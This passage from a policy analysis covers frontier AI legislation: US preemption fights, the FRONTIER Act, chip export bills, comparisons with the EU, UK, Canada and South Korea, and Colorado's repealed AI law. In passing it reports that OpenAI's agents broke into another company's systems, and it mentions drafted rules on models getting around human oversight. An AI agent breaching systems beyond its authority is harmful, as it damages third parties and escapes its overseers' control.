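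Opponents of preemption reply that Congress has a poor record of regulating technology and that the states have had to do it instead. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, warned that preemption would turn existing state protections from a minimum into a maximum. States could then do nothing about a new danger until Congress acted. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, another advocacy group, said that a national standard should protect people at least as much as it preempts. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes both men.

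The complaint that state laws form a patchwork is stronger for laws on how people use AI, such as in hiring, than for laws on frontier safety. The three state frontier laws already impose mostly the same duties, so frontier developers have more to fear from what a fourth or fifth state might require than from the current differences. Safety advocates want states to remain free to add requirements, so reducing today's paperwork would not settle the dispute.

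Delay makes it harder for Congress to preempt state AI laws. Andy Jung of TechFreedom, a think tank that favours light regulation of technology, pointed out that state laws already differ and that the problem grows as Congress waits. Each new law also gives another set of state officials a reason to oppose preemption.

### The Great American AI Act

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. The draft would impose binding federal rules on large developers and, in exchange, bar states for three years from regulating how companies develop models.

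The rules would apply to companies that have trained a frontier model and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. Each would have to publish a safety plan explaining how it assesses catastrophic risk, which the draft defines much as Illinois does. The plan would also have to cover the company's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model might get around human oversight. Before releasing a model, the company would have to disclose which risks it assessed and what it found.

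A licensed independent auditor with full access to the company's records, staff and systems would check every six months, twice as often as in Illinois, whether the company was following its plan. The draft set a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation per day, so a violation lasting 30 days could cost $30 million, compared with $1 million under California's law. It would also give $300 million over three years to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department office that tests models under voluntary agreements with developers.

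In return, states could not enforce laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. They could still regulate how people used AI and enforce general laws on privacy, consumer protection and civil rights. Trahan's office said the bill would displace a California law on disclosing training data and part of another on watermarking. It described the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois as "federalized", although Roll Call found that the draft did not distinguish this from preemption. The bill would have let state attorneys general enforce the federal standards.

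Both halves of the trade had a three-year sunset, meaning they would expire after three years unless Congress renewed them. Developers would then lose their protection from state laws, and the public would lose the federal audits and disclosures, so each side would have had a reason to negotiate a renewal. But a freeze of that length could have prevented everything the states did on frontier safety, because less than two and a half years passed between the introduction of California's SB 1047 and the signing of the Illinois law.

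*Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) lists two technology trade associations among the draft's supporters and the AFL-CIO, the main US trade union federation, among the critics of its preemption clause. Opposition from Trahan's own party was more damaging. The co-chairs of the House Democrats' commission on AI said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue". One of them, Ted Lieu, had led a bipartisan AI task force with Obernolte.

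The Democrats rejected more frequent audits and much larger penalties than any state had enacted, which suggests that preemption was the main obstacle. They also had a tactical reason to refuse, since a party that expects to win a majority can hope for better terms by waiting. House Democratic leaders were preparing their own AI agenda for the November elections.

### Eight committees and one week

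Obernolte and Trahan split the draft into 11 bills, each for the committee that handled its subject. A single bill could have gone to as many as eight House committees, any of which could have held it up. The Science Committee approved some or all of the 11 bills in July; Saxena's article is inconsistent about how many. None had reached the House floor by mid-September.

Splitting a bill makes the less disputed parts, such as research funding and teacher training, easier to pass but leaves the most disputed part on its own. Here that part was the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which Obernolte introduced on 23 July with five cosponsors and which went to the Energy and Commerce Committee. He hoped for a hearing in November and thought the pieces might be recombined for a floor vote in December.

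The FRONTIER Act would place heavier duties on larger developers. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) explains that a new under secretary of commerce would license the organisations that assess developers. The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's work on a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". This power would cover both internal use and public release of a model, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). A Los Angeles Times commentary, *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026), calls the bill the strongest federal proposal so far but expresses doubt that Congress would pass it without weakening it.

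Meanwhile, three senators were negotiating a separate bill: Republican majority leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz, and Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Because the majority leader and the relevant committee chair were both involved, the bill had better prospects in the Senate than most. It would have imposed a duty of care, requiring developers to take reasonable precautions against catastrophe, and stopped states from enforcing their own laws on some of the same risks. But Cruz cancelled a committee session on AI before the August recess to concentrate on child safety, and the negotiators had not published any text by mid-September, as Stan reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

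The proposals also differed on who should be able to stop a dangerous model. The FRONTIER Act gives the decision to the commerce secretary. The senators were considering letting the government block a release, with the company then able to challenge the decision in federal court. Anthropic circulated a draft bill that would require the Commerce Department to persuade a federal judge first. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that this draft would prevent every other federal agency from suspending a model. The choice matters a great deal to developers because an official can act within hours, while a judge may want evidence that nobody has yet gathered.

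Pressure on Congress peaked in mid-September, after OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems in July and several AI executives had called for slower development. The House had one week left before a break that would last until after the election. Liccardo and 106 other Democrats asked the Speaker, Mike Johnson, to cancel the break and vote on AI safeguards. Johnson had just said on television that Congress could not rush AI legislation. Trump said existing powers were enough, and Reuters took this as an indication that he would not sign a new law (*US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*, 2026).

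Bills expire if they haven't passed by the time a Congress ends on 3 January. Unless the FRONTIER Act became law in the last weeks of 2026, its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

### The measures that moved

Congress has passed narrower AI laws. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of a person without consent, including images made with AI. Online platforms must remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The Senate passed it unanimously and the House by 409 to 2. Its sponsors, Cruz and Klobuchar, got it through in months, but they had not finished a frontier AI bill by late 2026. The act addressed a harm with identifiable victims, had the First Lady's support, and put no duties on the companies that train AI models.

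Congress has also passed some AI measures on national security grounds. The defence bill that left out preemption in 2025 contained new rules on American investment in sensitive technologies abroad, including Chinese AI, as Mayer Brown's *2026 NDAA Updates To Outbound Investment Rule* (2026) describes. But it omitted the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American customers priority over Chinese ones in buying advanced chips. Nvidia, the main seller of those chips, had lobbied against the act with White House support.

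A year later, chip limits came much closer to passing. In November 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, briefly lost his job over an affair with a woman whom US officials suspected of being a Chinese intelligence asset, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). Members of both parties then pressed to add three bills to the new defence authorisation:

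- the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would let Congress block licences to export advanced chips to China
- the Chip Security Act, which would require location tracking for some chips
- the MATCH Act, which would tighten limits on China's access to chipmaking equipment

On 3 December Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the three bills the last approval they needed (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*). As of 4 December, the negotiators had not published the final text and neither chamber had voted on it. Sources also disagree on how long the main provision would ban sales of the most advanced chips to China. Lau and colleagues describe a permanent ban, while Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, gives a minimum of 18 months. Anyone relying on these provisions should check the enacted text.

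Adding a measure to a must-pass bill helps mainly because the president wants to sign the bill. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution said in Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) that Trump would have to accept almost anything in the defence bill because he wants the military spending. Party leaders and the chairs of the relevant committees can still each refuse an addition, which is why Scott's approval mattered. The defence bill also needs 60 votes to advance in the Senate, and in July 2026 a vote to begin debate on it got only 50, with 46 against.

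The chip bills were also ready when the scandal broke. According to Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*, the House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved the AI OVERWATCH Act by 42 to 2 in January. When OpenAI's agents caused alarm in the summer, members had several frontier safety proposals, but no committee had approved any of them. Under Kingdon's theory of policy windows, proposals that are ready when a window opens have a better chance of passing.

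### A new bargain over state law

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026. On 19 November, Trahan published a revised outline of the FRONTIER Act that would displace only state laws weaker than the federal one. It would also expand incident reporting and require audits and disclosure when developers use AI systems to help build new ones. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that Trahan might go ahead without him.

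On the same day, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, released an outline of the SAFE AI Act. It promises mandatory safety plans, incident reports, civil penalties and emergency authority to stop dangerous models. Jacobs called it a floor and not a ceiling for the states in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The three had not yet written the bill itself. (Senator Mark Warner has used the same name for a different proposal.)

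The federal proposals have become steadily less hostile to state law:

| Proposal | What would happen to state laws |
|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | States could not enforce most AI laws for ten years |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | States could not regulate model development for three years |
| Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar talks, September 2026 | States could not enforce laws on certain risks from AI models |
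| Anthropic's draft bill, autumn 2026 | Federal law would override some state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting |
| Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, November 2026 | Federal law would displace only weaker state laws |
| SAFE AI Act outline, November 2026 | States could adopt stronger protections |

A federal floor removes the objection that turned Democrats against the June draft, but it also removes most of what the technology companies and Obernolte would have gained from it. Developers would have to follow both the federal rules and any stricter state rules. Maloy's support is the best sign that a floor can attract Republicans, since she specifically praised the room it leaves for Utah's own laws. DeSantis and Blackburn have also defended state authority, but Maloy is only one member, and defending a state's right to regulate AI is easier for a Republican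 than voting for new federal regulation.

Democrats also disagree about which committee should write the law. Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado proposed a select committee on AI to handle the subject in one place. Chris Van Hollen of Maryland preferred a joint committee of the House and Senate to develop broader proposals while existing committees kept working on bills that were nearly ready. Ron Wyden, who will chair the Finance Committee, wanted to see details first, and Cruz said that taking the issue away from the current committees "makes no sense", according to Boston 25 News' *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*. In the House, some incoming committee leaders lobbied against a select panel to protect their jurisdictions.

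A new committee might help if it could send finished bills to the floor, because a broad AI bill would no longer need the consent of so many chairs. If it could only hold hearings, it would add another step at which a bill could be delayed. On 1 December Senate Democrats re-elected Chuck Schumer as their leader over Van Hollen, and Schumer had not said which arrangement he favoured.

House members have also formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, with two Democrats and a Republican as co-chairs and more than two dozen members. It plans to help write bills and to advise Congress quickly when an AI system fails. A caucus is an informal group and can't send a bill to the floor, so its value will depend on whether its members persuade the committee chairs.

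### The votes from January 2027

On 1 December, Lau and colleagues gave the Democrats at least 259 House seats and the Republicans 173, with three unassigned. The Senate count was 56 to 44. The table assumes that every member votes and that all Democrats support the bill.

| Step | Votes required | Democrats | Republicans required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 | At least 259 | None |
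| End debate in the Senate | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | At least 259 | Up to 31 |

If the Democrats won all three remaining House seats, they would need 28 Republicans to override a veto instead of 31. Absences would lower the number further, because an override takes two-thirds of the members voting.

Winning over four Republican senators looks possible. Thune and Cruz were both negotiating a frontier AI bill in 2026, and Cruz said after the election that he hoped the parties could find common ground on catastrophic risk. Democrats will also chair every committee, so Cruz will no longer be able to cancel a committee session.

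An override is much harder, because a quarter of Senate Republicans and about 18 per cent of House Republicans would have to vote against a president of their own party. Large cross-party majorities exist on related subjects. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill on energy permits that includes protections for electricity customers against the cost of data centres. But Republicans helped write that bill, and advancing it did not require overriding a veto.

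The Democrats could use their 56 votes to abolish the 60-vote threshold for legislation and send Trump a frontier AI bill without any Republican support, but he could still veto it. While he remains president, winning the four Republican votes needed to reach 60 would therefore achieve little unless he agreed to sign.

Trump's position may be less fixed than his statements suggest. In June 2026 he signed an order creating voluntary government reviews of new frontier models. In September he and six technology executives signed an accord that relied on voluntary measures but did not rule out regulation, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology suggested that Democrats align their proposals with the legislative framework the White House published in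 March. Its priorities include protecting children and holding down electricity costs, so Democrats could offer Trump provisions on those issues in exchange for frontier safety rules, which he has not asked for. Daniels doubted that they could do this and still convince voters that the law addressed all their concerns.

Attaching the rules to the defence bill would make them politically harder for Trump to veto. The new majority will write its first defence bill in 2027, and its committee chairs will decide which AI provisions to accept. If Congress keeps to its usual timetable, the bill will reach the president that December.

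## How have legislatures outside the United States acted?

Four cases allow a rough test of whether the Senate's 60-vote threshold and the many committees of Congress explain why the United States has no federal frontier AI law. If those obstacles were the reason, governments that face fewer of them should have found it easier to pass such a law, but the cases show nearly the opposite pattern.

| Legislature | Whose agreement a bill needed | Result |
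|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | The cabinet, backed by a large majority in the House of Commons | No frontier bill introduced |
| Canada | A minority government, at least one other party, and the Senate | Bill died in committee, January 2025 |
| South Korea | A single chamber, which the opposition controlled, and the president | Law passed in December 2024 |
| European Union | The Commission, the Parliament and a weighted majority of 27 governments | Law passed in 2024 |

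The system with the most veto players passed the most demanding law, while the system with the fewest did not produce a bill.

### The European Union

The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act set rules according to how AI is used. Software that screens job applicants would face strict rules and a spam filter would not, even if both ran on the same model. The proposal did not provide for general-purpose models, which can serve thousands of uses. Uuk (2026), in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*, recalls that his employer, the Future of Life Institute, and others pointed out this gap in a public consultation that August. Uuk helped shape the rules that eventually filled the gap, so he has a stake in this account.

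National governments took up the problem first. In November 2021 Slovenia, which then chaired the Council of national ministers, suggested that these models might need separate treatment. In May 2022 France, then the chair, proposed regulating them regardless of their use, according to TIME's *E.U.’s AI Regulation Could Be Softened After Pushback From Biggest Members*. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 made the gap hard to ignore, and in June 2023 the European Parliament voted for binding duties on all such models.

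The Council of the EU and the European Parliament wanted to regulate different things, according to the Council's negotiating note, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023). The Council wanted rules for general-purpose *systems* that might end up in high-risk uses, and would have let the Commission adjust the requirements later. Parliament wanted to regulate the underlying *models* before anyone built them into a product, and to write the requirements into the law itself.

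The European Commission suggested a compromise with light rules for most models and stricter ones for the most capable. In November 2023 France and Germany led opposition to it, and Parliament's negotiators ended a meeting early. Kai Zenner, an adviser to a member of Parliament, told the IAPP that when he left the room, he would have put the AI Act's chances at 10 per cent at most (*After unexpected roadblock, AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure*).

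On 18 November France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper. According to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*, they wanted developers to publish technical information about their models and follow a code of conduct, with sanctions only after repeated breaches. They argued that the risks lay in how people applied AI, not in the technology. They also had companies to protect, including Mistral AI in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, which were among Europe's few serious developers and had both spoken against regulating models. Cédric O, a former French digital minister who part-owned and advised Mistral, had warned in October that the Act could kill the company.

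The final negotiation began on 6 December and took more than 37 hours. In the first 22 hours, the negotiators settled the rules for models largely on Parliament's terms, according to Agence Europe. The code that the three countries had wanted in place of the law became a way for developers to show that they were following it. National governments then won most of the arguments about security. They obtained an exemption for military uses, an emergency procedure for police to deploy high-risk tools before the usual checks, and permission to use live biometric identification, such as facial recognition, in certain serious cases. Parliament had wanted to ban live identification. Each side could claim a victory, although Agence Europe does not report an explicit trade between them.

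The rules for models also involved a smaller compromise. The Council's draft of 28 November applied the stricter duties to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and required every developer of a general-purpose model to evaluate it. The final text lowered the threshold to 10²⁵ operations, which covers more models, but required evaluations only above that threshold.

All developers must now document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, with some relief for open-source models. Developers whose models pose "systemic risk" must also test them adversarially, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to order a model off the market or fine its developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover. The maximum fine for a company with $10 billion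 in turnover is therefore $300 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

The December deal still needed the approval of the member states, and France spent January looking for allies to reopen it. Genna (2024), in *The regulation of foundation models in the EU AI Act*, notes that some governments discussed reopening negotiations. In the Council, four countries can block a law if they have more than 35 per cent of the EU's population. France, Germany and Italy have about 47 per cent, so they needed only one more country. But Belgium, which chaired the Council by then, presented the text as something to accept or reject without changes, and the group broke up. Bertuzzi (2024) reported that Germany's digital minister was isolated within his coalition and gave way. Italy, which had no leading AI start-up to defend and was chairing the G7, did not want a fight. Without Germany,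 France and Italy had about 28 per cent of the population and would have needed at least two more allies.

France was also divided. Its economy ministry disliked the deal, but the culture ministry wanted the protections for copyright holders and the interior ministry was content with the exceptions for police. France eventually accepted the text in return for regular updates to the computing threshold and some recognition of trade secrets, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, Member States give green light to political agreement*. EU governments' ambassadors approved it unanimously on 2 February 2024, and Parliament passed it on 13 March by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions, as the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* records.

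Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), which monitors lobbying in Brussels, disputes how much the companies lost. It says Mistral and Aleph Alpha used their access to the French and German governments to weaken the rules on models. The claim is fair for ordinary models, since Parliament had wanted more than documentation requirements for them. But France, Germany and Italy had asked for no binding rules on models at all, and they did not get that.

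The Act's breadth probably helped it survive, because a government that disliked the rules on models would have had to defeat a law that also contained provisions its own ministers wanted. Obernolte and Trahan gave up that advantage when they split their American bill. Even after the Act passed, the EU agreed in 2026 to delay its rules for high-risk uses to December 2027 and August 2028, according to DLA Piper (2026).

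### The United Kingdom

The UK Labour Party's manifesto for the July 2024 election promised binding regulation of the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models. Labour won 411 of the 650 seats in the House of Commons. By convention, the House of Lords does not block bills that a governing party promised in its manifesto, so a frontier AI law would probably have an unusually easy path through Parliament.

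The British government never introduced its promised AI bill. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said he would "shortly launch a consultation" on the proposals. More than a year later the consultation had not appeared, according to *Labour must deliver its promised AI bill*, a PoliticsHome opinion piece by a parliamentarian who had asked the department for a date and received only a general statement. In January 2026 another questioner asked for the bill's timetable, and Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, answered that the government "does not speculate on legislation ahead of future parliamentary sessions" (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

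The King's Speech, which sets out the government's planned laws, opened a new session on 13 May and announced 37 bills. Osborne Clarke's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) covers those that touch on AI. A week later Narayan told the Commons that the government was making sure companies developed AI responsibly through the AI Security Institute (which studies frontier models), a larger industry of firms that check AI systems, and "robust regulation at the point of use", according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*. When members of the Lords raised AI legislation in July, the minister there pointed to a bill intended to make regulation support economic growth, Westminster Brief reports. The government's AI update of 7 September 2026 did not list a frontier bill.

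In the UK, Labour MP Alex Sobel was due to present an Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which would ban the development of AI far more capable than people. The campaign group ControlAI had been briefing parliamentarians on the dangers of such AI. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that ministers would not support the bill, though they were exploring narrower measures against national security risks.

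Parliament never voted on a frontier AI bill because ministers never introduced one. The cabinet is therefore a veto point. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he had to publish his reasons, and legislators could in principle have overridden him. But a British minister can stop a bill without announcing a decision, by not launching a consultation, so advocates have to guess which objection to answer.

Ministers' public answers suggest that they want growth and prefer to regulate how people use AI. Both concerns already existed when Labour promised the bill in 2024, so they do not fully explain the change. The large majority may even have made the promise easier to drop, because a government with a majority of more than 170 can usually ignore a small group of its own MPs who want a bill.

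### Canada

In June 2022, Canada's government proposed the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA), which would have set rules for AI systems across the country. AIDA was part of Bill C-27, which would also have created a new privacy law for businesses and an accompanying tribunal, according to Gowling WLG's *Federal privacy reform*. Two and a half years later, a House of Commons committee was still going through the bill clause by clause.

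On 6 January 2025, Canadian Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced his resignation and had Parliament prorogued. Prorogation ended the session, killed every pending bill and dissolved every legislative committee. Blakes' *Digital policy issues face uncertain future after prorogation of Parliament* explains that the government would have to reintroduce the bills and take them through three readings in each chamber again. An election on 28 April made their return even less certain.

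Prorogation killed popular and unpopular bills alike, so it tells us nothing about whether Canadian legislators would have accepted AIDA. The more useful question is why the bill was still in committee. Critics had three main complaints, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute:

- The government had drafted the bill through a closed process.
- Its scope and requirements were vague.
- No independent regulator would have overseen it.

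Mondaq's *The demise of the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA)* adds that many people were surprised to find AI rules in a privacy bill, and that the government had not significantly consulted industry or civil society beforehand. The government later proposed amendments, but according to the Montreal institute's article, they were too weak to fix the bill's basic flaws.

These complaints differ from the ones that American companies made about SB 1047. Many of AIDA's critics wanted regulation but thought this was a poor version of it, so the bill had few committed defenders. The government also lacked a majority and could not push the bill through committee alone. Combining the three measures made the bill harder to pass, because a dispute about any of them could hold up the others. In Brussels, a broad package gave reluctant governments something to lose if the law failed, but a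 package can also just accumulate disputes, as C-27 did.

Time alone does not explain AIDA's failure, since the EU took almost three years to get from a proposal to Parliament's final vote, only a few months longer than AIDA had. The EU's negotiators also faced an election, in June 2024, but missing that deadline would probably have delayed their law to 2025, whereas AIDA had to start over.

### South Korea

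South Korea passed its AI law during a constitutional crisis. On 26 November 2024, the National Assembly's science committee unanimously approved a text combining 19 AI bills, according to Yulchon, a Korean law firm. A week later, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law, and the Assembly impeached him on 14 December. On 26 December, the Assembly passed the AI Basic Act with 260 of 264 members in favour, according to IAPP's *South Korea's AI Basic Act puts another AI governance regulation*. The act took effect on 22 January 2026.

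Political turmoil ended Canada's bill but did not stop South Korea's. The main difference was that South Korea's bill was further along. When the crisis began, the Korean parties had already agreed on the text, and only the final votes remained. The National Assembly also kept sitting, whereas prorogation closed Canada's Parliament.

Much of the act is about helping the industry. It provides for a national body to direct AI policy, an AI safety institute, research, technical standards, training data, data centres, and support for start-ups, according to the US International Trade Administration. The same law places duties on businesses:

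- Companies that develop or deploy "high-impact" AI must meet transparency and safety requirements.
- Companies must label AI-generated material that people could mistake for real.
- Foreign companies above certain thresholds of users or revenue must appoint a representative in Korea.

South Korea's government can investigate companies, but Foley & Lardner's *South Korea National Assembly passes new AI bill* puts the maximum fine at about $20,000. That is a fiftieth of California's maximum for one violation and trivial for a frontier developer.

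Combining promotion with regulation probably made the act easier to support, because the companies that bore its costs also stood to gain. Legislators who cared mainly about competitiveness and those who cared mainly about safety could vote for the same bill. The act's small fines also gave the companies little reason to fight it. The vote is therefore better evidence that combining the two aims helps a bill pass than that Korean legislators would pass costly restrictions on frontier models.

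### How far the comparison goes

The number of veto points alone does not determine whether a government regulates frontier AI. The European Union has regulated it despite having many veto points, while Britain has not, even though it has few. Having few veto points allows a government to pass a law if it wants one.

The Senate's 60-vote threshold may still stop bills that would otherwise pass, and no foreign case shows how often this happens.

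Where AI companies are based might also explain the results better than institutions do. Most companies affected by the EU's strictest rules are American, and the European governments with a developer to protect resisted hardest. That would help explain US caution too. But Germany had Aleph Alpha and gave in before France did, and South Korea regulated AI despite having its own developers, though its fines are small.

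The cases may not be fully independent either. South Korea acted after the EU and may have followed its example, although *Korea's New AI Law*, by Lee-Makiyama, Parc and Lozano, argues that the Korean act does not descend from the European one. Labour also promised a law for only a few frontier developers, while the other three proposals covered AI much more broadly. Four cases with so many differences are too few to separate the effect of institutions from that of domestic industry, drafting or luck.

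## Do AI laws last once they are passed?

Companies that fail to stop a bill can keep fighting it after it becomes law. They can ask for a later start date, press for lenient regulations, sue, or lobby for an amendment. In *Reforms at Risk* (2008), the political scientist Eric Patashnik followed several major American reforms after enactment to see why some lasted and others eroded. He argued that lasting reforms break up the old set of interests around a policy and create new ones. People who benefit from the reform, or who have invested money on the assumption that it will continue, then resist attempts to undo it.

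Airline deregulation lasted partly because low-cost carriers grew up under it and did not want federal control of fares to return. The tax reform of 1986 closed many loopholes, but the lobbies that had wanted them remained intact, and Congress later reopened a good number. Kelman (2008) notes in *How to sustain reforms*, a review of Patashnik's book, that Patashnik chose reforms made for the general public without powerful groups behind them, and a safety law for frontier AI developers is a reform of that type.

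Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people, is the usual example of a law that created its own defenders. According to Patashnik and Zelizer, President Johnson was confident that seniors would mobilise to protect it. Unlike seniors on Medicare, people spared an accident by an AI safety plan would not know they had benefited. An AI safety law's defenders would probably have to be businesses, such as auditors who earn fees from it or developers who have already paid to comply.

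*How long do policy changes matter*, a study of referendums and legislation, found no sign that policies build their own support over time. It suggests that they most likely persist because people stop thinking about them once the campaign ends. If so, advocates mainly need to get a law through its first few years. This may be less true of AI laws, because companies employ lobbyists who keep paying attention after voters stop.

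### Colorado's repeal

Colorado enacted the first broad state law on AI, Senate Bill 24-205, in May 2024 and repealed it two years later, before it had taken effect. The law dealt with discrimination, not catastrophic risk. It covered "high-risk" systems that helped make decisions about people's jobs, loans, housing, insurance or health care. Developers and the businesses using these systems, known as deployers, had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, even if nobody intended it. Deployers also had to:

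- run a risk-management programme
- assess each system's impact every year
- tell people when AI was helping to make an important decision about them
- explain unfavourable decisions and offer an appeal

The state attorney general could seek up to $20,000 per violation. The bill passed the Senate 28 to 7 and the House 41 to 22, with about six House Democrats opposed, according to TSS Colorado's *“With reservations,” Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill*.

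Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, wrote to legislators that he worried about the law's effect on the industry and about a patchwork of state rules. He signed it because it would not take effect until February 2026, which he said left "ample time for any improvements", The Colorado Sun (2024) reported. Businesses were divided over the law. The Colorado Technology Association complained that its definition of AI could cover all software and that people could appeal any decision they disliked, but Workday, which sells software for managing staff, congratulated Polis on it.

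Polis, the attorney general and Senator Robert Rodriguez, the bill's main sponsor, promised almost immediately to revise the law, according to The Colorado Sun (2026). These were the three officials best placed to defend it. The long delay before the law took effect had helped persuade Polis to sign it, but also gave opponents almost two years to lobby before anyone could benefit from it.

Attempts to amend or postpone the law failed in the 2025 regular session. In August, Polis called a special session, mainly to close a $750 million budget gap, and put the AI law on its agenda. Legislators reached a tentative deal on a Sunday, but by Monday it was falling apart over how liable developers and deployers should be for discrimination. KUNC's *Colorado lawmakers abandon special session effort to tweak AI law* (2025) quotes Rodriguez as saying that business, labour and consumer groups had come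 together but "big tech" rejected the liability. He moved the start date to 30 June 2026 instead. Representative Brianna Titone, another lead sponsor, took her name off the bill in protest.

The 2024 law had set up a task force to review it, but Polis replaced the task force with his own working group, according to IAPP's *Amendments move Colorado AI Act's focus from risk to transparency*. The new group included technology companies, other businesses, labour and lawyers, and produced the framework for a replacement law.

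Pressure also came from outside the state. Trump's executive order of December 2025 singled out the Colorado law, and on 9 April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block it. The Justice Department asked to join the suit, arguing that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. Mondaq's *Colorado Repeals And Replaces Its AI Act* calls this the first federal intervention against a state AI law. On 27 April, at the request of both sides, the court barred Colorado's attorney general from enforcing the law or any replacement until it ruled on xAI's motion for an injunction.

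Legislators introduced the replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, on 1 May, and Polis signed it on 14 May. It passed the Senate 34 to 1 and the House 57 to 6, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). Mondaq's article suggests the lawsuit and federal opposition probably prompted the replacement. They may explain its speed, but state officials had been promising a rewrite since 2024, long before the order or the suit.

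The table draws mainly on Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026), a law firm's account of the change.

| Duty in the 2024 law | In the 2026 replacement |
|---|---|
| Reasonable care to prevent discrimination | Dropped |
| Risk-management programme | Dropped |
| Yearly impact assessment | Dropped |
| Report to the attorney general within 90 days | Dropped |
| Notice that a system is in use | Kept |
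| Explanation of an unfavourable decision | Kept, with a 30-day deadline |
| Appeal of an unfavourable decision | Kept as human review, where commercially reasonable |

Developers must also give deployers documents on a system's uses, training data and limits. Until 2030, the attorney general must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation before suing. But the new law also confirms that companies can be liable under existing discrimination law, and it voids contracts that would shift the cost of a company's own discriminatory use of these systems to someone else. Rodriguez said that "everybody lost and everybody won", as quoted in Axios' *Colorado lawmakers send new AI bill to the governor* (2026).

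The dispute then moved to the attorney general's regulations. The US Chamber of Commerce called parts of the October draft "operationally infeasible" and asked for at least 12 months to comply (Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*). EPIC, a privacy group, and two other organisations asked for stronger rules. The state adopted final rules in November, which gave xAI 28 days to seek an injunction, according to Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026). The law's requirements begin on 1 January 2027, but if xAI files, the attorney general can't enforce them until 14 days after the court rules. Anyone relying on the law may want to check whether xAI has filed.

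Colorado mostly fits Patashnik's theory, since the law had no beneficiaries by the time it was repealed. But some companies had already spent money on compliance programmes for the impact assessments, and the requirement was still repealed. The type of investment probably matters. A power company that owns tradable pollution permits has a reason to defend the permit scheme, because the permits lose their value if it ends. A company that has paid for one impact assessment saves the cost of the next if the requirement is repealed. Audits and safety plans for frontier models are more like the impact assessments, though a developer may defend them if it thinks they also keep out less careful competitors.

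### What the EU postponed and what it kept

The EU also weakened its AI law before the main duties began. In May 2026, its institutions reached a political agreement to delay parts of the AI Act, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026). The amending regulation, known as the AI omnibus, entered into force on 27 July, according to the National Law Review. Rules for high-risk uses such as hiring software had been due on 2 August but will now apply from 2 December 2027. Those for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, will apply from 2 August 2028. The omnibus also added bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material.

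The main official reason for the delay was that technical standards were late. The AI Act sets broad requirements, such as accuracy and human oversight, and leaves the details to European standards bodies. Companies that follow an official standard are presumed to comply. The European Commission asked the bodies to deliver the standards by April 2025, but they missed that deadline. Without the standards, each company would have had to work out for itself how much testing was enough.

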